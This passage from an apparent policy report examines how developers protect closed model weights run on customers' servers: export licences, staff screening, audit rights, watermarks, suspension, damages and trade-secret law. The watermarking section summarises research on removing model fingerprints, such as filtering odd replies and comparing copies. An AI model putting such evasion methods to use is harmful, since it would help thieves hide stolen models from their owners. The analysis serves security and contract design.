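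The November rule still affects some hosts because it requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries, with an exception for companies based in the United States. This could delay a server's delivery, but it does not affect who may administer the server.

### The June 2026 letter

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that required a licence before any foreign national could use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. The requirement applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality.

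Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send one without publishing a draft or waiting for comments. On 26 June it lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of organisations and their foreign employees. By the end of the month it had removed the restrictions on both models, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

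Lawyers disputed whether Commerce had the power to do this, because Anthropic's users only send questions to its servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that the export rules cover the release of technology and that Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside those rules. The essay says access to the weights themselves would probably count as a release, and Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls. A similar letter about a model on customers' premises would therefore be harder to challenge.

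Even then, how the weights are packaged could matter. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology isn't a release. On that reading, an administrator who copies a readable file from an ordinary container has received the weights, but one who is locked out by encrypted memory hasn't. It's harder to say whether an administrator who could open the file but never does has received them. The host would do well to ask a lawyer before relying on the distinction.

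Contractors could be a practical problem. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the exemption of 26 June, which mentions the listed organisations' foreign national employees but not their contractors' staff. If Commerce used the same wording for an on-premises model, a hospital could have permission to run it while its outsourced night shift did not. In June, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised Anthropic's customers to find out whether foreign employees or contractors had access, which a host with few administrators could do in an afternoon.

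Ordinary export restrictions also still apply. A host generally needs a licence to send closed weights to embargoed countries, to organisations on US blacklists or for certain military uses.

### A certificate instead of personal files

The developer can learn that the host carried out the checks without seeing any of the reports. For each person on the list, the host would certify which standard it applied, when it finished the check and when the next one is due. The reports stay with the host, the outsourcing firm or the screening company. Someone who fails never goes on the list, so the developer doesn't find out that the host considered them.

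Even "no convictions" is information about a criminal record, and Britain's data-protection regulator treats it as criminal-offence data. A host reveals less by certifying that the seven people on the server list met the screening clause as a whole, covering identity, references and whatever record check local law allows, than by listing the result of each check.

The list of names is personal data too. Under the GDPR, the host needs a legal ground for sending it, normally its own or the developer's legitimate interest in protecting the model, and must tell the people on it. Sending it to an American developer also requires an approved transfer arrangement, such as the EU's standard contractual clauses. The host could instead send staff ID numbers and keep the matching names itself. This would be only slightly weaker than the named list proposed earlier if the contract lets the developer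 request a name after an incident and the host can lawfully supply it.

The same issue is more serious when theft is suspected, because an allegation of a crime can also count as criminal-offence data. A host can still give Mistral all the incident details its contract requires on the first day without naming a suspect.

### When the developer starts to look like an employer

A developer that chooses the host's staff may become their joint employer, which means it shares an employer's legal duties towards them. Under American labour law, it might then have to bargain with their union or be held liable for unfair treatment.

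The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces that law, applies a rule from 2020, after a Texas court struck down a broader replacement in 2024. Under the 2020 rule, a company is a joint employer only if it has substantial direct and immediate control over matters such as hiring, dismissal, pay or supervision. It has that control over hiring if it decides which individuals another firm takes on. Setting minimal hiring standards isn't enough, but the rule's example is standards required by government regulation, so a long list that the developer wrote itself would be less clearly protected. Refusing to let another firm's employee continue working under a contract also isn't enough to make a company a joint employer.

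The screening clause should be reasonably safe under these rules if the host applies it. A right to keep someone away from the model's servers should be too, if that person's employer decides whether to give them other work. Interviewing candidates, setting shifts or ordering a dismissal would be much riskier. Discrimination and wage laws have their own tests for joint employment, so a court applying them could decide differently.

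A developer can also be liable without being an employer. In 2023 California's Supreme Court held that an outside company that screened job applicants could be directly liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. That case concerned medical questionnaires, but a developer that ran criminal-record checks for its hosts in California would face a similar argument, so it has good reason to leave those checks to the hosts.

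### One clause in Texas, Munich and Bangalore

Suppose a German insurer runs an American developer's closed model in its own data centres in Texas and Munich. Its employees look after the servers by day, and an Indian outsourcing firm administers them from Bangalore at night. The contract requires an in-person identity check, a ten-year criminal history check where the law allows, a web search, and a certificate before anyone gets access.

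In Texas, the insurer hires a screening firm and follows the steps in the Fair Credit Reporting Act. State law also sets a seven-year limit on reporting convictions, but not for jobs paying $75,000 or more, which many server administrators earn. If the office is in Austin, a city ordinance also requires the insurer to make a conditional offer before checking criminal history, although a 2023 state law restricting cities' power to regulate employment has put such ordinances in doubt.

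In Munich, the insurer first agrees on a questionnaire with its works council. It then asks the administrators about relevant convictions, tells them about the web search, and looks at certificates of conduct for the people who can open the server.

In Bangalore, the outsourcing firm does the checks because it employs the staff. India has no national criminal-record service for private employers comparable to Britain's. The firm can ask each administrator for a certificate from the local police, or pay a screening company to search court records, where common names and incomplete addresses can produce false matches. India's new data-protection law, which the government is introducing in stages, lets employers use personal data without consent to prevent corporate espionage and protect trade secrets. The provision refers to protecting the employer from loss, so the firm would have to argue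 that losing a client's model would harm the firm too.

| | Texas | Munich | Bangalore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries out the check | Insurer, through a screening firm | Insurer | Outsourcing firm |
| Source of the criminal record | Screening firm's report | The administrator's answers, with a certificate of conduct for a few | Police certificate or court search |
| Period covered | Ten years, for jobs above the pay limit | Usually three or five years, longer after some prison sentences | Depends on the local records |
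| Step most likely to cause delay | Disputed report | Works council's approval | Tracing records in several states |
| What the developer receives | Certificate | Certificate, with staff numbers | Certificate, passed on by the insurer |

All three groups can meet the clause, but the checks aren't equally thorough. A certificate that said only "screened" wouldn't show the difference, so the contract should include a page for each country stating which check the certificate stands for. The developer can then ask for stronger controls where the record check is weak. In Munich, that might mean having two people present whenever someone opens the server. The Bangalore staff can't touch the hardware, so for them the insurer should focus more on in-person identity checks and limits on remote access.

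The developer can't require staff at any of the three sites to be US citizens. But if Commerce sent it a letter as broad as the one Anthropic received, nearly all staff in Munich and Bangalore would need a licence, as would any Texas staff on temporary visas, however well the insurer had screened them.

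## Can the developer check that the host complies, and what can it do after a leak?

Developers can usually audit a host, but audits are better at finding careless habits than the one person who copied the weights. After a leak, a developer can stop serving the host, claim damages from it and sometimes sue the person responsible, but these steps can't recover a copy that has spread.

The hospital whose outsourced technician takes a backup of the model home on a portable drive is a useful test of these powers.

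### Who may audit what

Mistral AI can audit a direct customer once a year on ten business days' notice, and can still do so for a year after the contract ends. The customer must give the auditor access to its premises and computer systems. The audit can cover the whole agreement, so if the main contract has a confidentiality clause, the auditor may ask how the customer follows it.

A customer that buys through a reseller gets 30 business days' notice of an audit, or about six weeks. Mistral AI has to send an outside auditor with no competing interests, who checks compliance with the sections on the licence and on destroying copies when the contract ends. The duties to keep the weights secret and to get written promises from recipients are in other sections. Mistral could argue that the audit still covers these duties, because the licence permits use only "in compliance with these Terms".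 The hospital could reply that there would have been no reason to name two sections if the licence section already covered all the others. The audit clause doesn't apply to customers who get the model from a cloud provider and run it on their own servers.

Cohere gives ten days' notice of an audit and sets no yearly limit on the number of audits. It can do the audit itself or send the reseller or an independent auditor. The customer must provide reasonable assistance and access to information, but Cohere doesn't mention access to premises or systems. The audit covers the whole licence, which contains few security duties.

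Google's position is the hardest to establish because Google does not appear to publish the relevant clause. The clause, called "Reporting Verification", is part of Google's main agreement, and Google applies it to the rules on Designated Persons and security. The main agreement that Google Public Sector uses with American public bodies has no clause with that name.

Older terms give some idea of what it might contain. Google (2021) required customers of its ordinary cloud software to report their usage in writing within 30 days of a request and to provide information to verify the report. Google Cloud's air-gapped terms of February 2024 had a similar rule and also let the company "periodically audit" the customer. The 2026 version leaves out that passage, but the passage covered only the rules on software use, not the section on Designated Persons.

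If the unpublished clause resembles these, Google can demand a report and check it but may have no right to inspect the machine room. Google's support guidelines give its staff access to the equipment only for technical support. A missing inspection right would matter less for Gemini, because Google offers it on the air-gapped platform only as part of a service that Google operates, and the operators will see many of the accounts and logs in their daily work.

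| | Mistral, direct | Mistral, through a reseller | Cohere, through a partner | Google, air-gapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Ten business days | 30 business days | Ten days | Not public |
| Frequency | Once a year | Once a year | No limit stated | Not public |
| Subject | Whole agreement | Licence and destruction of copies | Whole licence | Includes the security measures; details not public |
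| Access | Premises and systems | Premises and systems | Information and reasonable assistance | Not public |
| After the contract ends | One more year | One more year | One more year | Not public |

### What an auditor could learn about people

Audit clauses like these come from ordinary software licensing, where the vendor mostly wants to find unpaid use. If an audit finds unauthorised use, Mistral can collect the missing fees or order the customer to destroy the extra copies. Direct customers with a usage limit also send Mistral a count of seats, pages or nodes every quarter. Cohere asks for usage reports too. Neither developer asks for the number of people with administrator rights, although that number would be a better indicator of the risk of theft.

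An auditor with access to the hospital's systems could still compare administrator accounts with the staff list, look for accounts belonging to people who have left, and read the outsourcing contract to see whether it includes a duty of secrecy. Door records would show who entered the machine room. If the contract required screening, the auditor could check the dates on the certificates without opening anyone's file.

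Finding the technician's copy would be much harder. Suppose the hospital's administrators open 5,000 sessions a year on the model's servers, and the technician copies the weights in one of them. An auditor who reads the logs of 100 randomly chosen sessions has a 2% chance of including that one. If administrators used a shared password in a tenth of all sessions, the same sample would almost certainly include at least one of those. Searching for large transfers would improve the odds, but backups are also large transfers, so the copy could pass for a legitimate backup.

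Even if an annual audit detected every theft, it would do so an average of six months late, since thefts can happen at any time. Advance notice of an audit also gives the host time to close old accounts and write missing policies. An auditor can partly counter this by asking for the account list from an earlier date, provided the host has kept it and server administrators can't edit it.

Hosts may delete system logs before the developer audits them. Digital Marketplace's *Google Distributed Cloud Connected*, Google's entry in a British government catalogue, says that the user decides how long to store these logs. A developer that audits yearly should therefore require hosts to keep them for more than a year.

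Outsourcing also makes compliance harder to check. Mistral's direct customers have to give it access to their own premises and systems, but the technician's employment contract and screening record are in the outsourcing firm's office, perhaps in another country. Mistral has no contractual right to go there unless the hospital obtained one when it hired the firm.

### Audits at air-gapped and regulated sites

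An auditor can't log in to an air-gapped system from outside, so they have to visit the site. The host may forbid visitors from bringing laptops or drives into the machine room, for the same reason that it forbids the technician. The auditor would then read the logs on the host's screen, with a staff member present, and take away notes that the host has reviewed. This makes it hard to run independent analysis software. A reasonable compromise is for the host to copy the relevant logs to a clean machine that stays in the building, and let the auditor bring analysis tools that both sides have inspected.

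Hospitals and banks also have to protect patients' and customers' data from the auditor. Logs of administrator activity rarely need to include prompts or answers, so the host can remove these, but it should not decide alone what to remove. Such hosts would probably find it easiest to accept an outside firm bound by professional secrecy, as in Mistral's reseller terms. A bank may also insist on screening the auditor, who would otherwise be another unvetted person near the server.

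EU financial regulation already requires banks to reserve the right to inspect companies that supply IT services for their critical functions. Banks can therefore hardly object in principle to a developer inspecting their data centres, though they will want limits on the inspection's length and scope.

The attestation heartbeat in the connected version of Gemini already checks the software continuously, so an auditor can use the visit to inspect the cabinet and check the badges and the people.

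### How a watermark traces a copy

A watermark in a model is a hidden feature that lets the developer recognise the model later. If each customer's copy has a different watermark, the developer can tell whose copy leaked. In its partner-served terms, Mistral AI tells customers who receive weights that it uses watermarking to trace each model it provides, and that this gives it no access to the copy or to the customer's data. The terms do not describe the method or how well it works.

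One of the two main approaches to watermarking a model is to hide a string of bits in its weights. Uchida and colleagues (2017) did this in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* by nudging selected weights during training so that a calculation with a secret key would produce the chosen bits. The developer needs the weights file to read the mark.

The other approach hides the mark in the model's behaviour. The developer trains each copy to give a particular answer to a few questions that nobody would ask by chance. The developer can then test a suspected copy over the internet without seeing the weights.

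Suppose the hospital's copy has ten such questions, and an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the planted answer to each. Someone fine-tunes the stolen copy, and it now gives only four of the ten planted answers. If the questions are independent, the chance that an unrelated model would match at least four is about 210 × 0.001⁴, or 1 in 5 billion. The developer can therefore be very confident that the model came from the hospital's copy, even though fine-tuning removed most of the planted answers.

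Both kinds of mark can survive ordinary changes. Uchida and colleagues could still read theirs after fine-tuning an image-recognition model or deleting 65% of its parameters. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted answers to secret questions in 11 language models, and the answers persisted through extensive fine-tuning. The rounding in quantisation can erase very small nudges to the weights, but it tends to do less damage to planted answers because quantisation is designed to preserve the model's behaviour.

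A thief who tries to remove the mark has much better chances. In *SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?*, Lukas and colleagues (2022) tested a range of watermarks for image classifiers and concluded that none was robust in practice. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and colleagues (2025) designed attacks that defeated ten recent schemes for language models while leaving the models useful. A thief could simply filter out odd replies to odd questions. Two thieves at different hosts could also compare their files, and differences in the weights would point to the marks.

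So a watermark is good evidence against a careless leaker but weak protection against a skilled one. It also works only if the developer finds the stolen model. The person who leaked Miqu posted it publicly, and Mistral's chief executive did not say whether Mistral had identified the customer through the copy's watermark. If a buyer runs a stolen model on private servers, the developer has nothing to test.

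Even a perfect watermark would identify only the hospital. Its administrators all work with the same file, so the technician's copy has the same mark as everyone else's. Giving each administrator a separately marked copy would make little sense, since they share one server and one backup. To identify the technician, investigators need the hospital's access logs, badge records and list of people with access.

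Presenting the watermark in court also uses it up, because thieves can filter out its secret questions once the developer reveals them. The developer therefore needs many questions per copy and should reveal only a few at a time. In earlier work, *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can hold many questions by putting 24,576 into an eight-billion-parameter model without noticeably harming it.

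### Suspension and destruction

Once it knows about a breach, a developer can suspend the host's right to use the model. Google can do this immediately if the customer breaks any of its access and security rules. Cohere can suspend a customer itself or require the reseller to do it, and reserves the right to build in measures that detect or prevent unauthorised use. Mistral AI can suspend a customer that breaches the partner-served terms, and the customer can appeal.

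Google can presumably enforce a suspension of the connected version of Gemini remotely, by ending the heartbeat.

A developer cannot suspend a model remotely behind an air gap, so somebody on site has to do it. Google's staff can switch the model off if they operate the system, but if a partner operates it, Google has to rely on the partner. Mistral acknowledges in its partner-served terms that it has no access to the infrastructure, so a host with readable weights could ignore a suspension until a court intervened.

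Suspension also deprives the hospital of a service its doctors or clerks rely on, while the technician's copy keeps working. Suspension makes sense if the host's security is so poor that a second theft is likely, or if the host refuses to cooperate. Otherwise, the developer might do better to leave the model running and threaten suspension to get the logs.

Termination usually takes longer because the host first gets time to fix the breach. Mistral gives partner-served customers 30 days to fix a material breach, and Cohere gives 14. A hospital can tighten its access rules in that time, but it can't undo a leak of the weights.

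When the contract ends, the host must destroy its copies within days and, under Mistral's partner-served terms, certify that it has. The certificate covers copies the customer holds on its own infrastructure, so the hospital could sign it truthfully while the technician still had the drive at home. A developer could close part of this gap by requiring the host to collect similar certificates from its contractors, but a contractor who had stolen a copy would sign one too.

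Certificates are more useful against forgotten copies. A manager who has to sign one may ask someone to look through the backup tapes and the old test server. Mistral and Cohere can audit for a year afterwards to check whether anyone searched. If every copy was encrypted and the key never left a protected server, the host can destroy the key and show the auditor a single log entry.

### Damages from the host

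A liability cap limits what one party can claim from the other. Mistral AI's partner-served terms cap Mistral's own liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with exceptions that include breaches of confidentiality. The terms don't cap the customer's liability, so a hospital that signed the published text would face unlimited liability for a leak. Cohere also caps only its own liability.

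Google Public Sector limits each side's liability to 12 months' fees and rules out claims for lost profits. It makes an exception for infringement of the other party's intellectual property, which it defines to include trade secrets. If private customers' contracts work the same way, the developer's ability to recover more would depend largely on whether the hospital itself infringed the developer's intellectual property.

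Suppose the hospital pays $500,000 a year and the leak costs Google $50 million. If the hospital only let too many people near the server, it broke its contract but didn't steal anything, so Google could probably recover no more than $500,000. If a hospital director had sold the weights on the hospital's behalf, that cap would not apply.

Google would probably struggle to argue that the technician's theft counts as the hospital's own. Courts generally hold employers liable for what staff do as part of their job, but not for what they do purely for their own ends. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an internal auditor who had posted the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. Morrisons had given him the data to pass to its external auditors, and he leaked it because of a grudge. The hospital has an even weaker link to the technician,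 who works for another company.

The hospital would still be liable for its own breaches of contract. Google's customers must have reasonable security measures so that only Designated Persons can copy the models, and a hospital without them would be in breach no matter who employed the thief. But if the technician was a Designated Person and the hospital had taken reasonable measures, the hospital may not have breached the contract.

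Unlimited liability also protects the developer less than it appears to. For customers outside the United States, Mistral's partner-served terms are under French law, which normally limits contract damages to losses the parties could have foreseen when they signed. The loss would be difficult to prove, since nobody knows how many customers a stolen model took away. A small hospital also can't pay $50 million. The public-sector agreement requires Google to carry at least $2 million of cyber insurance but has no similar requirement for the customer. A developer that wants to be able to collect damages would ask hosts to insure against theft of the weights, and the insurer might then inspect the host's security.

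### Claims against the technician

The developer usually has no contract with the technician, who works for the outsourcing firm. In general, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so the developer can't sue over the secrecy clause in the technician's employment contract.

A short promise to the developer, signed by each person with access, would solve this, and the signature page proposed earlier could include it. Some legal systems, including England's, also let two parties give an outsider the right to enforce their contract, so the hospital and the outsourcing firm could give the developer that right in theirs. In the United States, the signature page should mention that people may disclose secrets confidentially to the authorities to report a crime. An employer whose agreement omits this notice can't claim extra damages or legal fees from the person who signed it under the federal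 trade-secrets law.

*Epic Systems v. Tata Consultancy Services* shows what a direct contract can do. Epic sells medical-records software, and one of its customers, the hospital group Kaiser Permanente, hired the Indian outsourcing firm Tata to help test it. Between 2012 and 2014, Tata employees downloaded more than 1,600 of Epic's confidential documents with the login of a colleague, who had obtained it by posing as a Kaiser employee. Tata used some of the documents to compare Epic's product with its own.

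Epic had a 2005 confidentiality agreement with Tata and sued for breach of contract as well as theft of trade secrets. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld $140 million in compensation and allowed punitive damages of up to the same amount. Epic won that money from a large company and could never have collected it from the employee who shared the login.

Even without a contract, trade-secret law applies to anyone who takes a secret by improper means. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court can order the technician to hand over the drive and stop using the model. In extraordinary cases, it can have the drive seized without warning. Quickly finding out who else has a copy would help the developer more than any damages the technician could pay.

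The main American computer-crime law may be less useful. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant had not broken this law when he looked up a number plate for money, because he was entitled to use the database. An administrator with permission to read the weights could make the same argument. Limiting permissions therefore also makes prosecution easier, because a technician who had to get round an access restriction could not use that defence.

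Theft of trade secrets is a separate crime, with a maximum of ten years in prison, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both offences. He had copied documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account. Ding worked for Google itself and took designs rather than model weights. No court appears to have decided a case about language-model weights stolen from a customer's premises.

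### Can weak personnel rules cost the developer its trade secret?

American law protects information as a trade secret only if it is valuable because others don't know it and the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. EU law has a similar test. A closed model's weights easily meet the first condition, so a thief's lawyer would argue that the developer failed the second by letting dozens of strangers handle the file.

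A company can share a trade secret with business partners without losing legal protection for it. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), Rockwell, a maker of printing presses, had given drawings of its parts to outside machine shops. The shops had promised confidentiality, but Rockwell had done little to make them return the copies. A lower court threw out the case, but the appeals court revived it because precautions cost money and the law doesn't demand perfect ones. Whether precautions are reasonable depends on how much more protection would have cost and how much it would have helped.

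*Turret Labs v. CargoSprint* (2022) is more worrying for a developer. Turret Labs had licensed its air-cargo software to Lufthansa, which decided who could use it. Turret Labs accused a competitor of gaining access under false pretences and copying the software. The court dismissed the claim. Restricting access was not enough, because Lufthansa controlled that access and Turret Labs had not alleged that Lufthansa or the other users had any duty to keep the software confidential.

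Google and Mistral's partner-served terms should meet this standard. Google combines a duty of secrecy with limits on access and a list of security measures, and Mistral requires a written promise from everyone who receives the weights. Cohere's position is weaker. Its licence makes the products confidential, which Turret Labs could not show for its own product, but contractors don't have to sign anything and Cohere's documentation allows customers to replicate the containers anywhere. A defendant could argue that these protections fall short, though a court might well accept the customer's promise as sufficient.

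A developer is unlikely to lose the case just because there were no background checks. Courts mostly look for confidentiality agreements, restricted access and passwords. Ignoring its own rules could hurt the developer more. If Google knew that a host had named 200 Designated Persons and did nothing, the defendant could argue that Google did not treat the weights as secret. Never using an audit right may therefore weaken the developer's case somewhat, and a few routine audits would give it evidence that it protected the weights.

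### Once the weights are public

Information that everybody knows can't be a trade secret, even if a thief made it public. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court refused to stop people from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because so many websites had copied it that it was probably no longer secret. The person who first leaks the weights remains liable, but somebody who innocently downloads them a month later probably isn't.

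A leaked file can remain a trade secret if it is taken down quickly. In *Silicon Image v. Analogix* (2008), a federal court in California accepted that information can stay secret after being posted online if the posting is so obscure or brief that few people in the industry learn of it. If the hospital reports the leak on the first evening and the file comes down after 20 downloads, the developer still has a case. The developer probably no longer has one if the file has been on a popular site for a week.

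A leak also weakens the developer's position towards its other hosts. Under Mistral AI's partner-served terms, information stops being confidential when it becomes public through no fault of the recipient. The hospital that leaked the weights couldn't use this exception, but a bank that had the same model and played no part in the leak could. The bank would still have to obey the licence, but its duty to keep those weights secret would largely end.

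A developer could in theory use copyright against people who download leaked weights, but it is unclear whether copyright covers weights. American copyright requires a human author, and an automatic process sets the weights. Developers still invoke copyright when they need a website to act quickly. In March 2023 Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against a program for downloading the leaked LLaMA model. GitHub took the program down, but the weights stayed available elsewhere.

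### Reasons to stay silent

A host that discovers a theft has good reasons to delay reporting it. The report may lead to a suspension, an expensive audit and a claim for damages. The managers who would write it may also have chosen the outsourcing firm.

Suppose, using invented figures, that reporting a leak would cost the hospital $2 million in lawyers, lost service and a settlement, while staying silent would cost it $10 million if the developer traced the leak. Silence is then cheaper on average if the chance of being traced is below 20%. If the developer promised early reporters gentler treatment and the cost of reporting fell to $500,000, silence would be cheaper only if that chance were below 5%. A watermark encourages reporting by raising the chance of being traced.

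Harsh liability can discourage a host from reporting a leak. Under Mistral's partner-served terms, the hospital already faces unlimited liability for the leak itself, so hiding it for a month adds little to what the hospital might owe. A better clause would cap damages for a host that had followed the access rules and reported the leak within a day, and remove the cap for one that concealed the theft. The host would still have a strong reason to prevent leaks, because the cap would apply only if it had followed the rules.

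Some companies conceal breaches even under legal scrutiny. In 2016 hackers took the data of 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000, had them sign confidentiality agreements and kept the breach quiet for a year. A jury later convicted its security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation into Uber's earlier security failures. A hospital would not normally risk prison just for delaying a notice that its contract with a software supplier requires.

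The developer may not want a public dispute either. Other customers would learn from a lawsuit that the product can leak and that the developer sues its customers. The hospital's lawyers would demand documents about the developer's own security and ask why the developer had not insisted on stricter rules. Mistral does not appear to have sued anyone over Miqu, and Epic sued the contractor but not Kaiser, its customer.

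A dispute with a host would therefore most likely end in a private settlement. The settlement might include a payment, new access rules and a ban on the outsourcing firm's access to the model's servers. Both companies would want to keep it confidential, so other hosts and their technicians would never learn what consequences followed the leak.
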